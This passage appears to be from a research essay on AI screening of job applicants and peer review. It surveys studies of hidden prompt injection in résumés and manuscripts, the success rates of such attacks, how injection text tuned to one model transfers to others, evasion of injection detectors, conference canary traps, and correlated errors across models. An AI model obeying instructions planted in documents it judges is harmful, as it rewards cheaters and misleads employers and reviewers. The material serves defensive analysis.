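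When the screening models saw only the letters, they scored those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.45 points above average. Letters by the lowest-scoring writer, a small Llama model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below average. When the screening models also saw the candidates' CVs, the leading writer's advantage shrank to 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash then showed the strongest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. By comparison, well-matched candidates outscored moderately matched ones by an average of 2.25 points on their CVs alone.

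Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points can still decide who gets past a cutoff. In the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker candidate because of the model that wrote their letter. Applicants who used the free models that run on a laptop did worst, so some of this harm falls on people who can't pay for a better model.

The screening models also tended to agree about which AI wrote the best letters. On a scale where 1 means two screeners ranked the writers identically and 0 means their rankings were unrelated, average agreement was 0.63 for letters alone and 0.27 when the CV was included. Pagan and colleagues attribute much of this agreement to simple features of the text, such as how readable it is and how closely it follows the job advertisement. An applicant who uses a model whose letters are widely favoured therefore gains a little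 even at employers with different screening models. Polyculture would not reduce this gain, though it would reduce the added benefit of matching a particular screener.

Two studies cited by Pagan and colleagues suggest what happens when most applicants use AI. Wiles and Horton found that giving AI tools to both sides of a labour market increased applications without making matching more efficient. Galdin and Silbert studied Freelancer.com and found that written applications became much less informative, so employers hired the most able workers 19% less often. Employers can lose useful information this way even if nobody cheats.

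### How often hidden text works

The hireEZ data include no hiring decisions, so they can't show whether hidden text helped anyone, but controlled tests can. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two models ranked ten made-up résumés for an IT support job. In each trial, one résumé contained an added sentence that either praised the candidate or gave an instruction to rate them above everyone else.

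| Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Places gained with praise | Trials with a gain | Places gained with an instruction | Trials with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the others | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 86% | 4.1 | 85% |
| As good as the others | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 7% | 2.4 | 60% |
| One of the weaker five | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 41% | 6.5 | 93% |
| One of the weaker five | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 7% | 2.6 | 46% |

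Among equally good candidates, praise worked 86% of the time on one model and 7% on the other, so an applicant who had practised on DeepSeek-V3.2 would have badly misjudged how well praise worked on GPT-4o-mini. The instruction's success rates were much closer, at 85% and 60%. How much a cheating applicant gains from knowing the employer's model therefore depends on which trick they use.

Baxi and colleagues then added the sentence to more of the résumés. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the average gain shrank steadily and almost disappeared once about 80% of the candidates had the sentence, because they were competing with one another for a fixed number of places. All the candidates in this test were equally good, so the smaller gain isn't evidence that the model had started selecting on merit again.

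Only about 1% of real résumés contain hidden text, but how much cheats compete with one another depends on how many of them there are for each place. The average pymetrics position has 2,400 applicants, and 1% of that pool is 24 people. If the employer interviews ten, those 24 are already competing among themselves.

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models on 150 pairings of real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles. An attack counted as successful if the model moved the candidate into a higher category, such as from "not a match" to "potential match". Hidden keywords were the least effective of the four types of attack, succeeding 7% to 23% of the time on ten of the twelve model set-ups. The most effective type succeeded between 33% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the set-up.

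The trick that real applicants use most works worst on most language models. That suggests they are copying an old method and have not adapted to the new screeners. The trick may still be sensible for applicants who don't know which system an employer uses because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, many products still match keywords before a language model assesses the application.

Hidden keywords succeeded 82% and 94% of the time on the other two set-ups, both versions of GPT-5 with reasoning set to the minimum. The 94% rate was for GPT-5 mini, and it fell to 9% when reasoning was set to high. Two employers using the same model can therefore have very different weaknesses if they choose different reasoning settings.

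The attacks also helped clearly unsuitable people. Three human judges agreed that 19 candidates did not match the job, and the models normally rejected almost all of them. With hidden text, the models moved these candidates into a higher category 42% of the time.

To defend one of the models, Mu and colleagues added a warning to its instructions and gave it extra training, which together reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 26 percentage points. But the share of honest candidates whom the model accepted also fell, from 46% to 27%. If only one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text, the defense would turn away far more honest candidates than attackers.

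Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had more success with safeguards on four newer open-weight models. The safeguards label the résumé as untrusted and separate it from the employer's instructions. The best one cut the rate at which models obeyed instructions in résumés from about 96% to below 6%. A warning alone stopped every attempt on GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying such instructions under a stronger safeguard that worked well on two other models. Roy and colleagues left open whether the safeguards also change how the models judge honest résumés.

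In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request reversed a decision, comparing the model's stated reasons with the résumé revealed a new error or contradiction. A recruiter therefore has a chance of noticing the attack by checking those reasons against the résumé, but not by reading the recommendation alone.

A vendor can add safeguards like these to its own product without changing the foundation model, so two products built on the same model could differ greatly in how often a trick works on them. The number of employers using a particular foundation model is therefore a poor estimate of how many are vulnerable to the same trick.

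### The comparison nobody seems to have made

To learn whether people cheat more because employers share a screener, someone would have to compare cheating across vendors with different market shares. No such study seems to exist. The hireEZ résumés came through a single platform, and the pymetrics records cover a single vendor.

The longer hireEZ set might contain some of the necessary data, since it draws on several applicant-tracking systems. But simply comparing the rate of cheating across those systems could mislead. People often send the same résumé to many employers, so hidden text aimed at a dominant vendor's system also reaches the systems of smaller vendors. The rates could then be the same even if the dominant vendor was the reason people cheated.

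A more informative study would follow one occupation or region while a vendor gains or loses several large employers there, and check whether the rate of hidden text changes. Tests like the pymetrics games would allow a cleaner comparison, because practising one vendor's games is unlikely to help much with another's. Either study would need vendors' records, which Bana told Smith most vendors keep private. Her own team's access to the pymetrics data ended in December 2025.

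## What peer review shows about one exploit working across different tools

An author who hides an instruction in a research paper doesn't know which AI model will read it, or whether any will. Reviewers who use AI usually choose their own tools, often against the rules. Peer review is therefore a good test of how well one exploit works across different tools when no institution has imposed a common model. The test is imperfect because many reviewers may choose the same popular chatbot, and nobody appears to have counted which tools they use.

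Enough reviewers use AI to make an exploit worth attempting. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, cites an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at one large conference in 2024 were AI-assisted. Papers with such a review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

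### Eighteen preprints with hidden instructions

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding text for AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review. Lin searched for the hidden phrases and found 18 such papers, described in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2026). Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained an instruction to recommend acceptance, two contained both, and three contained an outline for a flattering review.

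Seven of the papers contained the same sentence word for word. Lin took this as a sign that authors were copying one another, much as job applicants seem to copy the trick of hiding keywords in résumés. Nothing suggests that the authors tuned the text to a particular model.

The true number is probably higher, because the search could find the text only where authors had left it in a public version. Lin found no examples on four other preprint archives, and none in published papers at that time. By November 2026, some had appeared in published papers, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis retracted an article from a biomechanics journal after its authors confirmed that they had hidden instructions for an AI reviewer.

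Some authors see hiding prompts as self-defence. The Blog of the APA's *LLM usage and manipulation in peer review* (2025) describes one who began doing so after a journal rejected a paper because of a review the author believed was AI-written, although the other two reviewers had leaned towards acceptance. An author of one of the 18 preprints defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break a ban on AI. Lin doubts this because these instructions all asked for praise, whereas a real trap would ask for something neutral or absurd, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author.

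Conferences responded with penalties. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) may reject every submission by an author whose paper contains such an instruction, even if that author didn't know about it. This penalty is a stronger deterrent for authors with more submissions. Suppose hidden text raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 40%. An author with one submission gains on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeds 37.5%. If the author has four other submissions that would also be rejected, that threshold falls to about 11%.

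Journals have different rules on whether reviewers can use AI. Lin cites a study of 100 leading medical journals, of which 46% banned AI from peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. An author therefore often can't tell from a journal's rules whether a model will read the paper.

### ICML's hidden phrases

ICML hid instructions of its own for its 2026 conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers placed each reviewer under one of two policies. Policy A banned large language models (LLMs), while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish a review. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that both policies were acceptable.

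For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid in the file an instruction to include both in the review. A person reading the paper would not see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and copied its answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases.

The odds of drawing any given pair were below one in ten billion. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review. The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Of these, 51 had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and ICML removed them from the pool.

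ICML requires submissions to have a "reciprocal reviewer", someone who reviews other people's papers in return. 398 of the flagged reviewers were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML rejected the 497 papers that depended on them, about 2% of all submissions.

Shortly before the submission deadline, ICML's organisers tested the hidden instructions on leading models, and most models followed them more than 80% of the time. These tests are better evidence that the exploit works across tools than the 795 flagged reviews are, because ICML doesn't report which tools the 506 reviewers used. In principle, they could all have used the same chatbot.

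The flagged reviews also can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers gave the file to a model that ignored the instruction, or noticed the phrases and deleted them. People knew about the method for almost the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could avoid it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method may catch only the most careless copying.

A later survey suggests that ICML caught only a fraction of the reviewers who broke its no-LLM policy. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) reports that 22.5% of responding reviewers under that policy admitted using an LLM. ICML had more than 17,000 reviewers. If half of them were under the no-LLM policy, the 506 ICML caught would be about 6% of that group, roughly a quarter of the share who admitted it. The comparison is rough because only 1,486 people answered the survey, including reviewers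 who were not under the no-LLM policy, and some may have used an LLM without copying its text.

ICML's instruction was also harmless. A model can include two odd phrases and still give the reviewer an honest assessment, but not if it follows an instruction to praise the paper. A model trained to resist manipulation might therefore comply with the first instruction and refuse the second. High compliance at ICML shows that hidden text reaches many models and that they often act on it, but it doesn't show that an author could use hidden text to change the models' verdicts.

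### The same instruction on different models

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether one exploit works across different models. They hid the same instruction, which asked for a positive review, in 898 papers and had 12 models review each paper with and without it. Of the papers each model scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction, adding it raised 71% to 8 or higher on Gemini 3 Flash, 67% on GPT-4o-mini and 56% on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. On GPT-5.4 it raised fewer than 2%.

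The three Gemini models in the test responded similarly, but among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o-mini was among the easiest to manipulate and GPT-5.4 among the hardest. An exploit that works on a company's older model may fail on its newer one, and reviewers who use the same brand of chatbot may have different versions.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) used ten models and 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Added praise raised the share of papers with a favourable score from 54% to 100% on GPT-5-mini. The gain on Gemini 2.5 Pro was smaller, from 94% to 100%, because the model already scored nearly every paper favourably. Human reviewers had given favourable scores 43% of the time.

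Keuper also added a sentence calling the paper bad, and the share of favourable scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to zero. The model was very easy to manipulate, even though authors seeking praise could gain little because most of its scores were already favourable.

Three of Keuper's models barely reacted to either sentence. More than half of their reviews also gave scores that weren't on the conference's scale, and Keuper suggested that models might resist manipulation because they follow instructions badly. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 resisted Li and colleagues' instruction and still produced usable reviews.

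A much smaller test found no clear effect. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) took wording from the real preprints, hid it in two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o to review each one five times. With the wording added, one paper's average score rose from 8.3 to 8.7 and the other's stayed at 8. Collu and colleagues then wrote their own instructions, which misled models from three companies in tests on 26 rejected papers. These instructions worked much better when the attacker knew which model the reviewer was using.

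### Why the studies disagree

Three studies tested GPT-5-mini and got quite different results. The third is *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Papers | Measure of success | Result on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keuper | 1,000 | Share of papers scoring 6 or higher | Rose from 54% to 100% |
| Li and colleagues | 898 | Share of papers first scored below 8 that rose to 8 or higher | 7% to 8%, depending on the conference |
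| Zhu and colleagues | 1,441 | Changes in ratings and in listed strengths and weaknesses | Minor for general instructions, substantial for more specific ones |

The results differ partly because the studies measure success differently. A paper whose score rises from 5 to 6 counts as a success in Keuper's study but as a failure in Li and colleagues'. Lenient scoring also affects these measures. Collu and colleagues' two papers already scored 8 or more, so their scores had little room to rise.

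Another part of the difference comes from the human reviewer's instructions. Zhu and colleagues told the model to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score, while Keuper asked for an ordinary review with a score. Lin also found that hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. An author can therefore find one reviewer easier to manipulate than another, even if both use the same chatbot.

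Whether an exploit works also depends on the software that reads the document. In his main experiment, Keuper put the added sentence directly into the text given to the models, so it always reached them. When he tested document readers separately, ChatGPT and two tools that extract text from the file passed on words that a person couldn't see, while Google's Gemini chatbot and a tool that reads images of the pages did not. A Gemini model that follows hidden instructions when a programmer supplies the extracted text may therefore never receive them through Google's website.

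Changing an instruction's wording can reverse which models are more vulnerable. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tried four instructions from the real preprints on 100 ICLR papers. The instruction that worked best on DeepSeek's model raised the average score that model gave by 2.80 points, but raised GPT-5's by only 0.20. A different instruction raised GPT-5's by 1.24. Researchers who test only one instruction can easily mistake a model's resistance to it for general resistance.

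These differences make it hard to give a single rate at which exploits transfer. In the fraudster's calculation, *q′* was the chance of success at institutions that don't use the target model. In peer review, that chance depends on the model version, the reviewer's request and the document reader as well as the exploit.

### Exploits built for one model and used on another

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether hidden text tuned to one model works on others. They had a model rewrite the text for up to three rounds, using the text's scores as feedback, and then tried the best text for each model on two others. The table gives average scores out of 10.

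| Reviewing model | No hidden text | Text built for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text built for DeepSeek-V3 | Text built for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 10.00 | 8.82 | 9.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.84 | 10.00 | 9.78 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.77 | 5.88 | 7.96 |

Text built for Gemini kept 94% of its effect on DeepSeek and 35% on GPT-5. Text built for DeepSeek kept 61% on Gemini and 5% on GPT-5. Text built for GPT-5 kept 94% on Gemini and worked better on DeepSeek than on GPT-5. Transfer between two models is therefore stronger in one direction than the other, and a model that is hard to fool protects its own users more than users of other models.

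In the earlier example of an applicant choosing between gaming and learning, using five different models made learning the better choice only if a trick kept less than 25% of its effect on the other four. Five of the six transfers measured here exceed 25%. Scores are capped at 10, however, so transfer may look more complete than it is. Without the cap, a text might score 12 on the model it was built for and 10 on another, but the table would show 10 for both.

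Zhou and colleagues then asked DeepSeek to look for hidden instructions before scoring. It detected 99 of 100, and the average score fell from 10 to 7.27, close to the average without hidden text. When they had a model write new text designed to avoid detection, DeepSeek found only 24 of 100 and the average rose to 8.11. A filter that catches the copied sentences in the 2025 preprints could fail against an author who tries harder to avoid detection.

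The models in this test date from 2025. Hidden instructions may transfer less among the newest models if others resist them as well as GPT-5.4 did. But Li and colleagues tested all 12 models with a simple instruction, not one that a computer had improved over several rounds.

### Rewording alone

Authors can raise their scores from AI reviewers without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science or knowing which model would review them. The best method succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had initially suggested rejection. It raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and by 0.88 when GPT-5.4 Mini was.

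Li and colleagues' hidden instruction did not raise any paper's score to 8 or higher on GPT-5.4 Mini. The two studies measure different things, but together they suggest that a model can fail to follow an author's instructions and still be influenced by the phrasing. Gal notes that the rewording is also hard to distinguish from ordinary editing.

Rewriting more of the paper may work better. Wang and colleagues describe a study that used an AI reviewer's comments to revise whole papers repeatedly without changing the methods, data or results. The revisions succeeded 75.1% of the time across three reviewing models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points. Another study they cite found a smaller average gain of 0.45 points, and also found that AI reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do.

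A paper can deserve a higher score after rewording, because clearer writing improves it. But Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers made 391 edits to break the link between papers' evidence and their claims. AI reviewers' scores did not change significantly more than they did after cosmetic edits. If a model misses a broken argument but gives a higher score for a better-phrased abstract, some of that increase is probably undeserved.

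Rewording an abstract in Gal's experiment took about five minutes and cost about $1, so an author could prepare versions for ten different models for about $10. The author can submit only one version, so using a variety of reviewing models still limits the gain if those models prefer different phrasing. Gal's result, obtained without knowing the reviewing model, suggests that models often prefer similar phrasing.

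All of these studies measure an AI tool's output rather than a conference's decisions. Wang and colleagues found little evidence so far that manipulation has changed official decisions. At ICML, Dudík found that assigning reviewers to the permissive policy instead of the ban had almost no effect on scores or decisions. This result offers limited reassurance because many reviewers under the ban used an LLM anyway, and the experiment did not compare manipulated papers with honest ones.

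### One AI reviewer for every paper

An author's calculation changes when the conference itself supplies the AI reviewer, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did for its 2026 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that one system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that entered full review, at under $1 per paper.

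The system examined each paper in five stages, covering matters such as correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before finishing. It did not give a score or recommendation, and it did not replace any human reviewers. Everyone could see that the review came from an AI.

Suppose that a paper has three human reviewers, each with a 10% chance of taking a score straight from a chatbot, and that an exploit works on 60% of chatbots. The exploit then has a 17% chance of affecting at least one review. If a conference uses one system to read every paper, an exploit that beats the system can affect every paper that contains it. Thousands of authors could use an exploit that only had to be found once, so selling it might be worthwhile.

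Authors can also prepare for a known AI reviewer. Biswas and colleagues published details of the system's prompts, which would help an author build an approximate copy to practise on. AAAI also sent the AI reviews to authors, so those whose papers were rejected could use them to revise before submitting elsewhere. Much of that revision would be real improvement, but respondents to AAAI's survey worried that authors would start writing for the AI instead of improving the science.

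AAAI made exploits less valuable by having its AI system write reviews without scores. A manipulated review could affect a decision only if it persuaded someone who could also read the paper and at least two human reviews. Of the committee members who responded, only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. When a reviewer secretly copies the verdict of a manipulated chatbot, the score goes directly into the decision. The official system may therefore have less influence on each paper, though it reaches more of them.

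A central system also gives the organisers control over the document reader and the reviewing instructions, which vary most when reviewers choose their own tools. The organisers can check every submission for hidden text and repair one system when they find a problem. These measures don't stop authors from rewording their papers. Authors would have more incentive to do so if a future conference let its system score papers or reject the weakest ones. The gains would largely cancel out once every author did it, as they do when job applicants compete for a fixed number of interviews.

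### The dispute over organisers' hidden prompts

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, hid its own instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because that breaches confidentiality. Several reviewers objected publicly, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

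Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made the hidden text visible. He initially rejected one paper because he wrongly thought its authors had added the text, but withdrew the rejection after finding more hidden text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The NeurIPS organisers said they were telling anyone who noticed the prompts not to penalise the paper.

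Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the review copy of her own paper. She called the approach a "poor mechanism" that might catch some bad reviews but wouldn't solve the larger problems of peer review. She thought reviewers were getting too much of the blame for those problems.

Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers copying AI text without effort. A hidden phrase does have an advantage over software that guesses from the style whether an AI wrote something. Wang and colleagues report that one such detector gave its maximum AI score to 28.2% of 969 NeurIPS position papers, but to only 12.7% when it analysed the text in shorter pieces. An organiser who relied on it could have accused more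 than twice as many people by changing that setting.

Protection against false accusations depends on how unlikely an honest reviewer is to use the phrases by chance. At ICML, an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both of a paper's phrases by chance. The NeurIPS examples in The Transmitter are ordinary academic expressions, so one of them alone would prove little. NeurIPS declined to give details, saying that disclosure would make the method less effective. Outsiders therefore cannot check its error rate.

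Organisers who use this method rely on the same weakness they forbid authors to exploit. If developers train models to ignore everything in a document that looks like an instruction, authors' hidden requests for praise will stop working, and so will the conferences' method of catching careless reviewers.

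## How far different models share the same weaknesses

An institution that changes vendors to escape a known exploit hopes that the new model has different weaknesses. In the peer-review tests, some pairs of models had different weaknesses and others shared them, but the tests covered only a few kinds of hidden text. Researchers have far more data on whether different systems make the same ordinary mistakes, which they began studying long before language models existed.

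### Programs written separately

One way to protect critical software is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions at once and accept the majority answer. Engineers call this N-version programming. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together once in a million cases.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255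 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot about 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also raised the possibility that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If that also happens with screening models, careful testing could leave each model with fewer flaws but a larger share that other models have too.

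Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. The 1986 paper had claimed only that the method was less reliable than independence would predict, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used five coding tools and 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had made the same mistake in geometry. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different coding tools and both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

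Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that combining different models worked better than using one model repeatedly, but the gain was less than half of what independent failures would have produced, and no combination beat the best single model.

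### Shared data and commercial systems

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues trained some groups of models on identical examples and others on separate examples from the same source. They linked shared training data to more uniform failures. The two kinds of group had almost the same error rates, so an institution that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference in who was affected.

Their results for shared foundation models were mixed. In the image tests, models built without a foundation model unexpectedly failed more uniformly than those that shared one. The researchers suspected that the models built from scratch had all learned the quirks of one collection of celebrity photographs, while the foundation model's much larger training data had kept the others from doing so. Two vendors that each build their own model could therefore have very similar weaknesses if they train on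 the same narrow set of past cases.

Connor Toups and colleagues then studied nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, sold by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft between 2020 and 2022. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), they analysed 1.7 million data points and found that, in every group, the systems all succeeded or all failed on the same case more often than they would by chance. When one company improved its system, the benefits went mainly to people whom the other companies' systems already handled correctly, and the shared failures were the slowest to disappear.

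### When two models are both wrong

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. To avoid counting this, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

*agreement on errors = (questions where both chose the same wrong answer) ÷ (questions both got wrong)*

Across 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The questions had four options, so models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

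On the Stanford data, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy made a larger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on errors about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the second leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 points higher when the models shared a company, 7.6 points higher when they shared an architecture, and about 5 points higher when both were highly accurate. So a buyer who replaces one company's best model with another's may see less change in errors than the switch of supplier suggests.

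A model from Google and one from the software company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer comparing brands would have had no reason to expect them to be so similar.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They rated 450 of these pairings themselves and treated the gap between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The correlation was 0.02 higher for models from the same company, but that difference could have been chance.

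This probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. If a researcher rated a good résumé too low, every model that rated it correctly would appear to make the same error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

In one simulation, employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). When the 20 employers each used a different language model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure doesn't show how many were wrongly excluded.

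### Hard questions and shared habits

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenged this way of measuring similarity, arguing that some questions are harder than others for every model. Garg had also worked on the 2025 study.

Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy, so each model gets 5% of them wrong, and half are hard, so each model gets 45% wrong. Each model is then wrong on 25% of the test. Two independent models would both be wrong on 10.25% of the questions, even if they shared nothing except the test. Ignoring difficulty would give an expected figure of only 6.25%. A tempting wrong answer can similarly make models choose the same option more often.

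When Jo and colleagues allowed for differences in question difficulty, the excess agreement between models shrank sharply and sometimes became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, a question that all of them missed counted as hard, and the models no longer appeared to share mistakes. When they added other companies' models, some of those questions looked easier, and OpenAI's models appeared similar again. They also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any amount of agreement.

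If an institution uses a second model to check the first, the second won't catch mistakes that both make, whether the cases are hard or the models share a weakness from similar training. The cause matters more when the institution is choosing a replacement. Changing vendors won't help if the cases are hard for every available model, but a differently trained model might help if the weakness comes from similar training.

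### Evidence from newer models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that choose the better of two responses, a task close to screening. They converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)*

where *n* is the number of judges. The table shows results for 400 pairs of responses.

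| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges in the first row came from three companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Pairs of a leading model and a small one averaged only 0.07. Adding weaker models was therefore the most effective way to get different mistakes, but the vote of all 11 judges was slightly less accurate than the vote of the three best.

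When Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among the leading models barely changed on this dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This answers part of Jo and colleagues' objection, but the measure of difficulty came from the small models, and a question that is easy for them may still be hard for a leading one.

Smaller tests also suggest that a model's vendor is a poor guide to which other models share its errors. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly,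 but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

The forecasting evidence that different models make similar errors is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which changed little when Spiro excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro puts the typical correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

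Much of the 0.77 correlation may come from how Spiro defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome. All the forecasters face the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all their errors in the same direction. If half of the events happen and two people each pick a random number between 30% and 70% for every event, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.95 even though they share no habits. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared habit.

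### From shared mistakes to shared exploits

Models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same exploits, because a cheat can search for inputs that ordinary cases rarely contain. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, for example, one fault made a program fail on only 607 of a million random cases, but someone who knew the trigger could have made the program fail far more reliably.

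Overlap can also be one-sided. The students' mistake about straight lines made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. The first failed whenever the second did, but the second failed on only 16% of the inputs that exposed the fault in the first. Hidden text in the peer-review tests also transferred unevenly. A correlation gives a single number for each pair of models, so an institution can't use it to judge whether switching from one to the other is safer than switching back.

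Whether models share a weakness also depends on which ability the exploit targets. Multiple-choice tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, while instruction injection depends on whether a model obeys commands in the material it is judging. Developers can train a model to resist such commands without changing what it knows. In the peer-review tests, GPT-5.4 resisted a hidden request that usually worked on GPT-4o-mini, another OpenAI model. Two models could also make quite different mistakes about chemistry and still obey the same planted sentence. Most leading models obeyed such a sentence in ICML's tests.

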